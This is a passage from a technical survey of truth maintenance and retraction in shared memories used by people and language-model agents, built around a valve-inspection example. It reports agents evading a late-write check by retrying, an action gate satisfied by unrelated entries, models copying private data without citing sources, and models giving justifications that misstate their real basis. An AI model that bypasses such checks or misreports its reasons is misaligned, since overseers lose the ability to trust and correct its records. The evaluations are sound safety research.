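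Checking each entry separately can leave the store with more errors than before. Suppose *x* should be 0 and *y* should be 1 − *x*. The store contains *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, so only *x* is wrong. The model leaves *x* at 1 and changes *y* to 0. The check on *x* fails, but the check on *y* passes, because 0 is the correct result for the wrong *x*. If the store accepts the new *y*, both entries are wrong. Something similar would happen in the valve store if a model replaced kilopascals with pounds per square inch. The new E would follow correctly from the new unit and would still record an overpressure.

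Lin and colleagues compare four rules:

- *Accept all* keeps every proposed value.
- *Atomic acceptance* keeps the whole proposal if every check passes, and otherwise rejects all of it.
- *Sequential local acceptance* goes through the entries in order and checks each against the values already accepted or kept.
- *Ancestral acceptance* keeps a value only if its own check passes and the checks on all the derived entries behind it pass too.

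They applied the rules to 130 proposals from the model DeepSeek Flash. Accepting everything made at least one correct entry wrong in 13 cases, and sequential local acceptance did so in 5. Atomic and ancestral acceptance never did, and ancestral acceptance improved the store in 67 cases, compared with 48 for atomic acceptance. However, ancestral acceptance also blocked some correct updates from a second model, GLM, whose 114 proposals did no damage under any rule.

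Lin and colleagues prove that atomic and ancestral acceptance never make a correct entry wrong, under these conditions:

- the sources don't change during the repair;
- the dependency record is complete and has no loops;
- a fixed rule determines one right value for each entry from the entries it depends on;
- a value that passes its check is right whenever the entries it depends on are right.

Much like ancestral acceptance, MemoRepair republishes an entry only after its rebuilt prerequisites have passed. When an entry is rejected, Lin and colleagues keep its old value, which may contain the error, while MemoRepair leaves the entry unavailable. A missing entry is usually safer when the goal is to contain an error, but the order to shut the line is an exception.

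The last condition is the hardest to meet for entries written in ordinary language, where another language model might do the checking. If the check on entry *j* wrongly passes a bad value with probability at most α*ⱼ*, the chance that ancestral acceptance makes a given correct entry wrong is at most the sum of α*ⱼ* over that entry and all the derived entries it depends on. For a chain of ten checks, each with a 2 percent error rate, the limit is 20 percent.

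## Several reasoners writing to one store

In a shared store, the person who withdraws a premise may never have met the people who drew conclusions from it, and some of them may already have acted on those conclusions.

Suppose three people look after the valve notes, each with a program that maintains their own entries. The technician keeps A (the unit) and C (the reading of sensor 7). The engineer keeps B (the rating) and D (the reported crack), and has derived E (the overpressure) and F (the damage). The operator has used F to derive H (the leak) and G (the order to shut the line). The operator has also told the engineer about H, which the engineer records as another reason for F.

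### One withdrawal under three schemes

Around 1990, several groups worked on this problem, which they called distributed truth maintenance. Bridgeland and Huhns (1990), in *Distributed Truth Maintenance*, and Huhns and Bridgeland (1991), in *Multiagent truth maintenance*, wanted reasoners to agree on shared entries while keeping their other beliefs private. Their 1991 algorithm guarantees consistency within each reasoner's beliefs and across the group's shared data. If a consistent state exists, the algorithm either finds it or reports failure.

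One simple way to keep shared entries in agreement is to run Doyle's two passes across the group. Suppose F currently rests on E when the technician withdraws A:

1. The technician tells the engineer that A is *out*, so E and F go *out*.
2. The engineer tells the operator that F is *out*, so H and G go *out*.
3. The operator tells the engineer that H is *out*.
4. The engineer finds that D supports F, and tells the operator that F is *in* again.
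5. H and G come back *in*, and the operator tells the engineer about H.

The engineer has to wait for the third message before looking for other support. Until it arrives, H still appears to be *in*, and the engineer could make F depend on H. If the engineer later withdraws D, two more messages are enough to put F, H and G *out*.

*Distributed Belief Revision* (Malheiro, Oliveira and Jennings, 1994) uses a looser scheme, in which only the reasoner that derived a shared entry revises it. That reasoner sends the new status, without the reasons, to everyone it shares the entry with. Withdrawing A takes one message, from the technician to the engineer. F is still supported by D, so the operator receives no message.

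Withdrawing D then leaves F and H in place. The engineer's program treats H as an assumption because it came from someone else, so F still seems to have a reason. The operator's program treats F the same way, so H seems to have one too. Nobody sends a message, and the line stays shut because the engineer and the operator are relying on each other. Malheiro and colleagues knew that a reasoner that receives an entry without its reasons can't check the entry's foundations, but they accepted this because they wanted each reasoner to be free to hold its own justified opinion.

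In *DATMS* (Mason and Johnson, 1989), reasoners exchange assumptions and nogoods (de Kleer's contradictory sets) but don't have to agree. In the valve store, F would reach the operator with the label {A, B, C} and {D}, and H would return to the engineer with the same label. The technician withdraws A by sending the nogood {A} to the engineer and the operator, and the engineer withdraws D by sending {D} to the operator. The loop causes no trouble, and anyone who still trusts A can ignore the nogood and keep E.

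| What the reasoners exchange | Messages to withdraw A | More messages to withdraw D | Entries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statuses that must agree | 5 | 2 | B, C |
| Statuses that only the originator revises | 1 | 0 | B, C, F, H, G |
| Assumptions and nogoods | 2 | 1 | B, C |

These counts leave out some of the work. To send only two messages, the technician has to know that the operator, two steps away, has entries that depend on A. Otherwise the technician must notify everyone. Keeping labels current also requires messages when someone adds a reason. If the inspector's report arrives after the overpressure, the engineer has to send the operator a new label for F, although the operator already accepts F.

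Thilo Horstmann proposed a compromise in an abstract in Paulokat's collection *(A)TMS in Expert Systems* (1992). Reasoners send each belief with a compact account of its foundations, and if a foundation later fails, the receiver can go back to the sender. An operator who had accepted F because of A, B and C would ask the engineer whether F still held, and the engineer would cite D. The reasoners exchange this extra question and answer only when someone needs them. They may disagree about anything that doesn't affect the question they are working on together.

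Full agreement may also take more work than it is worth. Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, argue for revising part of a plan only when the expected benefit justifies the work of finding and changing it. *Improving Assumption based Distributed Belief Revision* (1995) uses two levels of consistency, depending on how relevant a belief is, to reduce the data that reasoners exchange.

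With a single central store, the technician could withdraw A once and nobody would have to pass the withdrawal on. *Northeast Artificial Intelligence Consortium Annual Report* (Meyer and Conry, 1989) includes a truth maintenance system for several agents that share one knowledge base. But a central store doesn't help a reader who looked up the order a minute before the withdrawal and has already acted on it.

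### Entries that others may not act on yet

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating recording an entry from deciding to rely on it, in a memory that several language-model agents share. An agent works in a transaction, a group of reads and writes that starts from a snapshot of the store and can be cancelled by the agent. The agent's new entries begin as tentative, and other agents don't see them at the normal reading levels.

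When the agent asks to commit an entry, MemTX makes four checks:

1. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9. Users, the system itself and highly trusted tools have that much authority.
2. The entry must be valid at the current time.
3. It must not conflict with another entry. If a rival value entered the store after the agent's snapshot, MemTX rejects the new entry as a late write. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between two sources goes to the user for review.
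4. None of the entries it depends on may be facing revocation.

An entry that passes becomes committed. If the system's operators have marked its transaction as leading to outside action, the entry becomes action-safe, the highest stage.

A gate blocks an agent from doing anything irreversible, such as sending a refund, while there are tentative entries outside the agent's snapshot, including the agent's own drafts. The block lasts until someone commits or cancels those entries. In the valve store, an agent that had drafted F could not scrap the valve until F had passed the checks.

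For transactions marked for outside action, the gate also requires the snapshot to contain at least one action-safe entry. Li and colleagues confirmed with a scripted test that unrelated entries can satisfy this condition. For example, a well-checked note about a pump would let an agent scrap valve V, even if nobody had checked the reasons for scrapping V.

### After someone has acted

If a committed entry turns out to be wrong, MemTX follows the recorded edges to all its dependents. It revokes beliefs, and it quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies until someone can rebuild them. MemoRepair plans that rebuilding. If a dependent is an action that an agent has already taken, MemTX records that the agent should compensate for it, or logs it as a leaked effect if it is irreversible.

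Suppose the operator shuts the line and scraps V before the technician withdraws A. MemTX would revoke E, F and H, log the scrapping as a leaked effect, and record that somebody should reopen the line. It would not reopen the line itself, which is fortunate here because MemTX, like MemoRepair, withdraws every dependent without looking for other support, such as the crack the inspector found. Revocation is also final, so the engineer would have to write F again from D.

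The division into reversible and irreversible actions is fixed for each tool. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit actions whose status changes, such as a refund that an agent can cancel until the payment settles.

### Five and a half million states and ninety scenarios

Li and colleagues tested the program itself against rules it should never break, such as that no committed entry may depend on a revoked one, directly or through other entries. They enumerated every state the program could reach in ten steps with four entries and three simultaneous transactions, using two of its six types of entry and two of its four risk levels. None of the 5,530,160 states broke a rule, and neither did ten thousand random sequences of operations that used all the types and levels.

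The checking had exposed a bug in which the program could miss dependents that it should have withdrawn when an agent canceled a transaction. The checker found this because it worked out the dependents from each entry's provenance instead of relying on the program's bookkeeping. It could not have found a dependency that was missing from the provenance.

The next test used 90 scenarios in which agents share a memory. Sixty contain a trap, and the other 30 are controls in which the agents should be able to work normally, so a system that blocked everything would score badly. The traps include false tool results, updates that arrive late, and entries that remain after their source is gone. Another 56 scenarios, 40 of them with traps, combine several of these problems. Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight alternatives on five language models. The figures are the percentages of scenarios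 that the agents handled correctly.

| Model | MemTX, 90 scenarios | Best alternative | MemTX, 56 harder scenarios | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 76.8 |

On GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX did no better than the best alternative in the first set. But in a separate test with 24 refund episodes, the alternative let the agent send a refund based on a wrong value in a quarter of them, while MemTX prevented all such refunds with every model.

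These scores don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios to exercise the parts of their own protocol. In the harder set, each family of traps depends on one part, so a system without that part is bound to fail. The tests are more informative about which parts matter. Without the cascade that withdraws dependents, success on the 90 scenarios fell by about 11 percentage points. Treating dependents differently by type didn't change any score, because revoking all of them worked just as well. The benefit of treating them by type is the record of actions that somebody may need to undo.

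Most of the benefit of restricting what agents could read came from hiding uncommitted entries. In a scripted version of the 90 scenarios, the success rate was 68.9 percent when agents could read everything and 80.0 percent when uncommitted entries were hidden. All the stricter settings also gave 80.0 percent.

Strict control over actions can make agents fail more often when a store is new. When Li and colleagues applied the strictest risk level to every transaction in a store whose entries had not yet reached the action-safe stage, agents failed 13 to 17 more of the 56 harder scenarios. Once the entries had reached that stage, the strict setting made little or no difference for four of the five models.

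### Copying without citing

Li and colleagues state the main limit of their repair: "a derivation never written down is never repaired." Their tests include a case where the agents themselves fail to record some derivations.

In one ordinary scenario, an agent uses a loan applicant's private credit history to prepare a risk score for an outside investor. The agent lists the private records as sources, so MemTX detects that the score would reveal them and blocks it. In a harder family of scenarios, an agent copies private content into a shared summary and then acts on it. All five models failed every one of these cases, both with MemTX and with each of the eight alternatives. GPT-5.5 copied the content without listing its source, so MemTX had nothing to check.

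Retraction has the same weakness. If the operator copies "V was overpressured" into a handover note without citing E, the note will remain after A is withdrawn. Li and colleagues call for provenance that stays with content until someone acts on it, and regard this as the main open problem.

Agents also got around the check for late writes by retrying. MemTX correctly rejected an outdated value, but the agent then opened a new transaction, whose snapshot already contained the newer conflicting value. The outdated value no longer counted as late, so only the authority of its source mattered. On three of the five models, no system stopped any of the outdated values resubmitted this way.

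### Looking for invalidations when an agent returns

*TRACE* relies less on recorded edges, because it looks for possible dependencies when an agent returns to a task. Suppose the technician corrects the unit of sensor 7 while the engineer is on leave after writing E. When the engineer returns, TRACE compares the memory saved at departure with everything that has changed since. It first removes entries that have expired or have been explicitly replaced or revoked.

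For the rest, a broad scan flags changes that might undermine an entry, and a second step checks each pair of change and entry to see whether the change invalidates the entry for the current task. The scan could flag the corrected unit as a threat to E even if the engineer had never cited the unit. Many false alarms are acceptable in the scan because the second step can reject them, but a dependency that the scan misses will not reach the second step.

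Entries that survive must also pass checks on permission, date, purpose and source. TRACE then selects enough of them to cover the agent's unfinished duties. If it can't, it blocks the return or starts it afresh. TRACE does not remove a bad entry from the store for everyone else.

In the tests, one agent resumed work after four others had changed the shared state. In the part of the STALE benchmark where new events undermine old memories without contradicting them, TRACE reached 52.3 percent accuracy with a Qwen model, 88.8 with Gemini and 54.4 with DeepSeek. A reimplementation of MemTX reached 30.0, 62.3 and 26.9 percent with the same models. With Gemini, MemTX did worse than a simple baseline policy, which reached 70.3 percent. MemTX checks for competing values of the same attribute, and these scenarios contain few of them. Removing TRACE's search for implicit invalidations lowered its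 accuracy with Qwen by 26 percentage points.

TRACE had no consistent advantage when the new information explicitly replaced the old, as in the Memora benchmark. Ordinary memory systems can already handle those updates.

The search also takes many tokens. On a smaller set of STALE cases, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per episode, 2.3 times as many as the simpler policies, and reached 58.9 percent accuracy. CUPMem, which works out the consequences of each change when it is written, reached 80.6 percent with four times as many tokens as TRACE. As the time away grew, TRACE's accuracy fell from 73 to 43 percent and its token use more than doubled. In a store with many readers, each returning agent would have to repeat the search, whereas all of them could use the same recorded edge.

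### Who may retract

A false retraction spreads along the same edges as a true one. Suppose the team has withdrawn A, and someone wrongly reports that the inspector looked at the neighboring valve. Withdrawing D then removes F, H and G, and the operator may reopen a line with a cracked valve. The person reporting this didn't need permission to change the order, or even to know that it existed. Someone could therefore deliberately mislead the team by discrediting a true premise as well as by planting a false one.

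Malheiro and colleagues' rule that only the originator revises an entry would protect D from such a report, but it would also prevent the others from correcting A while the technician was on holiday. Their system makes an exception for contradictions. If any reasoner finds an entry contradictory, the others accept that it is false, and that reasoner becomes its owner. The others then ignore later messages in the entry's favor, so one mistaken reasoner could remove a true entry for everyone.

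MemTX gives some sources more authority than others, which has a similar drawback: it protects a high-authority premise whether or not the premise is true. If A came from a highly trusted equipment database, and a junior technician recorded the correct unit, MemTX would reject the correction. MemTX makes four checks before it commits an entry, but its protocol lists no comparable checks before an agent revokes one.

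Asking the agents to vote would not settle the matter either. *TRACE* cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model discussed questions with a misleading group and then consolidated its memory. Afterwards it gave wrong answers to 57 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

A safer design would record each retraction as an entry that others can dispute, like the withdrawal notes in Doyle's system. The team could also require a second person to confirm the withdrawal of any premise with many dependents, since a mistake there does the most damage.

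The team would still have to decide what readers see while a retraction is under review. At one of its stricter reading levels, MemTX hides every entry that depends on something facing revocation. This makes sense for an entry that recommends an irreversible action. But an unconfirmed challenge to D would also hide the order to shut the line, and the operator should keep following that order until someone has inspected the valve.

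## Readers who keep a belief after its support is withdrawn

Withdrawing an entry changes only the store, even when everyone agrees to the withdrawal. Suppose the operator reads E, which says that V was overpressured, and a day later the team withdraws A, the wrong unit, and E with it. The operator may still think of V as a valve that takes too much pressure, and the system has no dependency edge to that belief. A language model that has read E in its current conversation is in a similar position, because the text stays in its context after somebody says to disregard it. If developers have trained a model on E, they face the harder problem of making it unlearn E.

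### Beliefs that outlast a debriefing

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave people evidence about themselves and then withdrew it. The participants in their two experiments were 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Each participant tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters then told her that she had succeeded or failed. They had assigned these fictitious results at random in advance, and afterwards they explained this thoroughly.

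Participants understood and accepted that the results were fictitious, yet the results still influenced how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers who watched the participants and overheard the debriefing also kept much of their first impression of the participants' ability, so pride can't fully explain the effect.

Debriefing worked better when the experimenters also discussed how such impressions persist, which was generally enough to remove participants' mistaken views of themselves. Ross and colleagues suggest that biased explanations may cause the impressions to persist. For example, a student who hears that she did well might remember that friends often confide in her, and conclude that she is good at reading people. When she learns that the score was fictitious, she still has that memory. In truth maintenance terms,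 her belief now has a second justification, which she would not have looked for without the false score.

Later studies of other kinds of false belief found that debriefing can remove most such beliefs. In *Unringing the bell*, 52 percent of participants believed in an event that had not happened. That fell to 6.8 percent right after the debriefing, and three days later it was 8 percent among the 101 who answered a follow-up. False memories of the event faded more slowly, from 13.8 percent of participants before the debriefing to 11 percent right after it and 6 percent at the follow-up.

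*Debriefing works* followed up people who had read fake news stories. A week after the debriefing, they were more likely to say they remembered the fake stories they had already read than new ones, but they found the old ones less believable. Most of the memories that remained were of stories they no longer believed. This is roughly like keeping the text of a retracted entry in a store and marking it *out*.

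These studies asked about particular events and stories, whereas the 1975 experiments measured general impressions of ability, which may be harder to correct because many other memories can seem to support them. A retraction notice for A might therefore give the right unit and also warn readers that any belief they have formed about the pressure on V since 3 May may come from the error, even if they now have other reasons for it.

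### Language models that drop too much

Many language models make the opposite mistake and abandon conclusions that still have good support. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* with ten open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model must choose among three candidates by taking the one with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answers, the user withdraws the priority and asks again. The answer should stay the same in half of the cases, because the candidate who lost priority also has the highest score, and change in the other half.

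Before the withdrawal, the models were almost always right. Afterwards, they were right in 93.1 percent of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 percent of the cases where it should stay the same. In more than half of the cases where it should stay the same, they gave up a correct answer that the scores still supported.

Park and colleagues adapted three existing benchmarks in the same way. In bAbI, a model uses a series of movement reports to work out where a person is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from a set of premises. One ProofWriter-style example has the same form as F in the valve store: Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws the fact that Anne is blue, she is still quiet because she is kind.

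The table gives the ten models' average accuracy in percent. "With a reason" means that the model wrote a brief explanation before its second answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should stay, with a reason | Should change | Should change, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
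| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The high score on FOLIO when the answer should change is less impressive because the correct new answer there is always "unknown". A model that said "unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100 percent on those cases and zero on the others. On bAbI, the models that answered directly did worse when the answer should change, so they do not always err toward dropping a conclusion.

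The models also differed widely around these averages. When the chosen candidate should have stayed the same, Qwen3-32B was right 97.8 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1 percent, but Qwen3-14B was right only 17.1 percent of the time and OLMo-3-7B 0.2 percent. Size alone doesn't explain these differences. Even Qwen3-32B was right in only 28.2 percent of the ProofWriter cases where the answer should have stayed the same. The best models of 2026 are much stronger than these and may do better.

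Some of the written reasons show what went wrong. In one case, candidate S had priority and a score of 837. After the user withdrew the priority, two Gemma models chose candidate X for having "the highest score at 774", treating the withdrawal of S's priority as the removal of S. In a ProofWriter case, two Qwen models wrote that the remaining premises did not establish the statement, but then answered "false" instead of "unknown". Doyle used separate entries for a claim and its negation to prevent this confusion between *out* and false.

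Asking the models to reconsider helped little. Park and colleagues tried instructions such as telling the models to keep their previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. In cases where the answer should stay, these instructions raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be careful.

Training helped much more. After fine-tuning on examples of the candidate task, Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1 to 99.8 percent on the cases where the answer should stay. Across the four tasks, training on a task raised the average for such cases by 32 to 53 points. But models trained only on the candidate task gained 2 to 6 points on the other three, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 16.4 to 5.6 percent on FOLIO. The models may have learned patterns specific to each task more than a general method for checking what evidence remains.

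If the team announces only that A is wrong, every reader of the shared store has to work out what else still holds, which these models did badly. If the store has already relabeled its entries, the team can instead announce that E no longer holds but F still does, because of the crack the inspector found.

### The case against keeping track

In his 1986 book *Change in View*, reviewed by Feldman (1989), Gilbert Harman objected to the foundations approach, the view behind Doyle's system. He argued that people generally can't remember their justifications and shouldn't try, because the effort would clutter their minds with information they don't need. If they had to give up every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of their beliefs, a result he found implausible. He proposed that people should keep a belief until they positively believe their reasons for it are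 no good.

Harman interpreted experiments on belief perseverance as evidence that people don't track which beliefs justify which, so they can't tell when new evidence undermines the basis of an old belief.

Feldman objected that Harman had left out an obvious alternative, in which a person forgets the original justification but acquires a new one. Feldman no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him. He considered this enough to justify the belief. He thought a belief that next Sunday would be sunny would be unjustified if he had neither a forecast nor a similar general reason to trust it.

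The engineer could defend A in Feldman's way, by pointing out that the team's notes about its equipment are usually right and that nobody has questioned the unit of sensor 7. These facts make it reasonable to believe A, but they don't help anyone find what to withdraw when A turns out to be false.

### Contraction without recorded reasons

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors defended a coherence approach, in which a reasoner keeps a consistent set of beliefs and changes as little as possible when it has to give one up. Its best-known form is the AGM theory, which he developed with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson. In its usual version, a belief state *K* contains every logical consequence of its members. Contraction by *p*, written *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and as little else as possible. Expansion by *p*, written *K* + *p*, adds *p* and everything that then follows. Revision by *p* can contract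 by the negation of *p* and then expand by *p*, which gives (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

There is often more than one minimal contraction. If the team believes B and C and learns only that they can't both be right, it can drop either one. Gärdenfors settled such choices with an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, which ranks sentences by how valuable they are to keep. When two conflict, the team drops the less entrenched one, or both if they rank equally.

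This ordering can do some of the work of recorded reasons. Suppose the team withdraws E, the overpressure, from a belief state that also contains F, the damage. F survives exactly when

E < (E or F),

where < means "less entrenched than". If overpressure was the only reason to believe in the damage, the team would have no grounds for "E or F" without E. The two then rank equally, and F goes. If the inspector's crack also supports F, "E or F" would hold without E, so it ranks higher and F stays.

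Gärdenfors concluded that a reasoner with such an ordering has little need for separate justifications. He called it "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" and thought the benefit was small, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification.

Doyle replied that the two approaches differ less than their defenders supposed. His own program was also designed to change as few beliefs as possible. It could follow Harman's rule of keeping any belief that has caused no trouble if each belief *p* had a justification with an empty in-list and "*p* has been directly challenged" in the out-list.

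He also questioned the claim about computing resources. When justifications have no out-lists, the time for an update grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs. A standard way of storing an entrenchment ordering can take exponential space, and the AGM theory doesn't specify how to update the ordering after a new inference. When the inspector's report arrives, the team can record that D supports F, whereas with entrenchment someone would have to change the rank of "E or F" to convey the same thing.

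The ordering also doesn't fully replace the reasons. One proposed definition counts E as a reason for F if retracting E always means retracting F. Doyle pointed out that this fails when a belief has several independent reasons. If D and E each support F independently, F survives the loss of either one, so the definition counts neither as a reason for F.

The AGM theory and Doyle's system also differ when a withdrawn belief returns. AGM's recovery postulate requires that contracting by a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists recovery among the most debated topics in the field. For example, if "V is cracked" logically implies "V is damaged" and the team withdraws the belief in the damage, it must also withdraw the belief in the crack. If the team later learns that V is damaged by corrosion, recovery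 brings back the belief in the crack too, whereas Doyle's system keeps that belief *out* until someone has a reason for it.

*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two kinds of theory are mathematically equivalent, so the practical question is which record is easier to write and update. Doyle's answer seems right for a store with many authors, because an engineer can cite three entries much more easily than rank every combination of them.

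### Clutter in a store outside the mind

Harman's objection depends on the limits of a mind, so most of it doesn't apply to an external store. A disk has room for the dependency edges, and an ordinary program can follow them without showing them to the reader. Harman (1984) held that only explicit beliefs cause clutter, however many implicit ones a person has. Edges that a program follows for the reader take up no more attention than implicit beliefs do. Doyle added that people might prefer a system that reasons differently from them if they do better with it. He also noted that a system can record reasons and use them only when that seems worthwhile.

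The objection still applies to the people and models that write entries. The engineer has to notice that the comparison depends on a unit and cite it. Printing justifications next to every entry also creates clutter for a reader with a short context, which is a good reason to show such readers only the resulting status.

Gärdenfors's claim that people rarely withdraw justifications does not depend on the size of a mind, so it also applies to stores. If premises almost never fail, recording which beliefs depend on them is mostly wasted effort. But one false premise in a shared store can mislead every reader, so each successful retraction is worth more there than in a single mind.

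Harman's rule of keeping any belief that nobody has challenged is also riskier in a shared store. The rule makes sense for a person whose daily experience would expose a mistake. In the tests of shared agent memory described earlier, however, readers asserted nearly every false belief that nothing in the store contested, so an unchallenged belief may just be one that nobody checked.

### Whether the recorded reasons moved the writer

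When a language model writes an entry, it can also write a justification, but the justification is more text from the same model and may not describe what led it to the conclusion.

Park and colleagues found some evidence of this gap. Qwen models that wrote that a statement could not be derived, and then called it false, gave a reason that supported a different answer. The models' reports of whether they needed to look at the original evidence again were also unreliable. On three of the four tasks, they reported this need less often when the answer should stay the same, but on two of those three, FOLIO and ProofWriter, they got these cases wrong more often.

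Park and colleagues also blocked the last input position, from which a model produces the first word of its answer, from attending directly to the original evidence. On the candidate task, average accuracy fell by 12.3 points in the cases where the answer should stay the same, but on FOLIO it hardly changed. The FOLIO answers may still have depended on the evidence, because information from it could reach the answer through other positions. None of these tests can establish which premise influenced a model's answer.

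An unfaithful justification can both omit a true dependency and add a false one. Suppose a model concludes that V is damaged because it has read E, but cites an inspector's report because that looks more authoritative. The record lacks the edge from E to F and has an edge from the report to F instead. This does no harm if the report does describe a crack in V. When the team withdraws A, E is removed but F stays, and the report is a good reason to keep F even though it played no part in the model's reasoning.

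If the report concerns some other valve, the false justification keeps F in the store after its real basis has gone. A system like Tether requires every listed reason to hold, so a false edge can only cause an unnecessary withdrawal. In that system, F stays in the store because the edge from E is missing.

For retraction, then, it matters more that the cited entries are enough to support the conclusion than that the justification is an accurate history. The team could test this by giving a second model only the cited entries and checking whether it judges that the conclusion follows. Given only B and C, a careful checker should flag that the 520 has no stated unit. But a checker that assumes kilopascals, as the engineer did, would miss the same edge.

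An accurate history matters more when someone has planted an entry. A planted note might lead a model to read an ambiguous inspection report as evidence of a crack. If the model cites only the report, the dependency edges won't lead from the note to the conclusion. A log of everything the model had read would include the note, but also much that had no effect on the conclusion.

### Checking what a reader is about to assert

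He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, put a check on the reader's side. Their runtime verifier follows a conversation and tests whether a language model's next statement rests on anything the conversation has abandoned:

1. A language model called the Interpreter reads each message and sorts what it does into eight operations, such as observing, hypothesizing, undermining and revising.
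2. An ordinary program updates a map of the claims made so far. For each claim, the map records what it rests on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.
3. When the assistant drafts a statement, the program starts from the matching claim and follows the edges back to everything it rests on.

Let *D*(*c*) be the set containing the claim *c* and everything behind it, and let *S* be the claims that are active or resolved. The statement is grounded if

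*D*(*c*) ⊆ *S*.

If it isn't, or if no recorded claim matches it, the program flags it so the assistant can try again or a person can review it. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map and needs no further call to a language model.

Suppose the operator's assistant reads E before the team withdraws A. If the assistant later drafts a request for a new valve because V was overpressured, the program traces E back to A and flags the request. A reader can remember E as long as something stops it from using E.

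F is harder, because a single list of its reasons would cause the same over-retraction as in Tether. He and colleagues allow several records to make the same claim with different support, so the team could record one argument for the damage based on E and another based on D. The program would then have to match the assistant's statement to the argument based on D. Their definition also permits circular support, so if F and H rested only on each other and both were still active, the program would accept either one.

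Most of the experiments instead tested the map as a way to choose the evidence a model is given before it answers a question. One benchmark presents a stream of numbered facts and later replaces 35 to 40 percent of them. He and colleagues compared the verifier with an ordinary search that could return old and current facts together. On questions about a single current fact, five models scored 46 to 95 percent with the search and 94 to 98 percent with the verifier. On questions that required several linked facts, the scores were 4 to 13 percent with the search and 64 to 74 percent with the verifier.

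The gains were smaller in long, open-ended conversations. On questions whose evidence included a premise that someone later revised, the average score was 0.249 with the verifier and 0.202 with the search. The scores did not differ significantly when every premise still stood.

On the logic benchmark ReviseQA, the context changes seven times, and the model must judge a conclusion again after each change. The score at each point is the share of scenarios in which the model has answered every question correctly so far. Averaged across these points, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 39.6 percent with the verifier, while GPT-4o scored 34.5 percent reading the whole text without it. Even with the verifier, the best model answered all seven questions correctly in only 34.8 percent of scenarios, so having the right premises doesn't guarantee that a model will reason correctly from them.

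According to Park and colleagues, ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change. It therefore doesn't test whether a reader keeps a conclusion such as F after losing one of several reasons for it, which was the main weakness in their own study.

The Interpreter can also misread how a message affects earlier claims. It did well on ReviseQA, where it recorded a removal for 4,355 of 4,361 changes that retired a relevant premise. It had much more difficulty with a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers propose and reject explanations for a software failure. With full instructions and a summary of the current map, Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly the right operations on 63 percent of the turns. On the four turns where the status of a claim or the engineers' view of the problem shifted, it did so 30 percent of the time.

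When He and colleagues supplied the true dependencies, a program that followed them to the end identified exactly the right dependents in all 64 test scenarios. Without the program, GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain, about 550 tokens long, and 61 right when it had to find the chain in 51,000 tokens. As in the PACMI tests, a capable reader that can see a short chain gains little from the dependency edges.

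The main experiments did not measure how often the verifier catches a bad statement before the assistant makes it. The verifier also can't detect why the assistant made a statement. If the assistant's only reason for saying that V is damaged is its memory of the overpressure, but the verifier matches the statement to the crack the inspector reported, the statement passes. That is acceptable while D stands. But if the assistant then uses the same memory to exaggerate the damage in a new entry, and cites only D, later readers will find a record that looks well supported.

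## How the cases differ and what tracking would cost

Like a truth maintenance system on the store's side, a verifier on the reader's side can follow only the edges it has. The systems described so far differ in how they get those edges and in what they do with an entry that has lost one of several reasons.

| System | Who records the edges | Are the edges complete? | Does it keep alternative supports? | Can it rebuild an entry exactly? | Which error the design prefers |
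|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's module | the person or program that reasons | only if the writer reports every reason | yes | no, but it restores the old entry if a reason returns | neither, given complete edges |
| De Kleer's system | the person or program that reasons | only if the writer reports every reason | yes, every minimal set of assumptions | no, but the old entry stays available | neither, given complete edges |
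| Deductive databases | the program that runs the rules | yes | yes, stored or found by searching | yes | neither |
| Lean | the proof checker | yes, for formal reasons | no, one proof per theorem | it can recheck a proof, but a broken one needs a new proof | over-retraction |
| Tether | a language model, as it writes a verdict | nearly, if the reasons are in view | no | yes, by running the check again | over-retraction |
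| MemoRepair | it takes the edges as given | it assumes so | no | only outputs that a program can replay | over-retraction |
| MemTX | the agent that writes the entry | only if the agent lists every source | no | no, it leaves that to others | over-retraction |

A system that keeps no alternative supports has to withdraw F, the belief that valve V is damaged, along with A. This is acceptable in the agent systems because an unnecessary check usually does less harm than acting on a false entry. De Kleer's system instead keeps every alternative support, so its labels can grow exponentially.

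### Derivations that a machine sees

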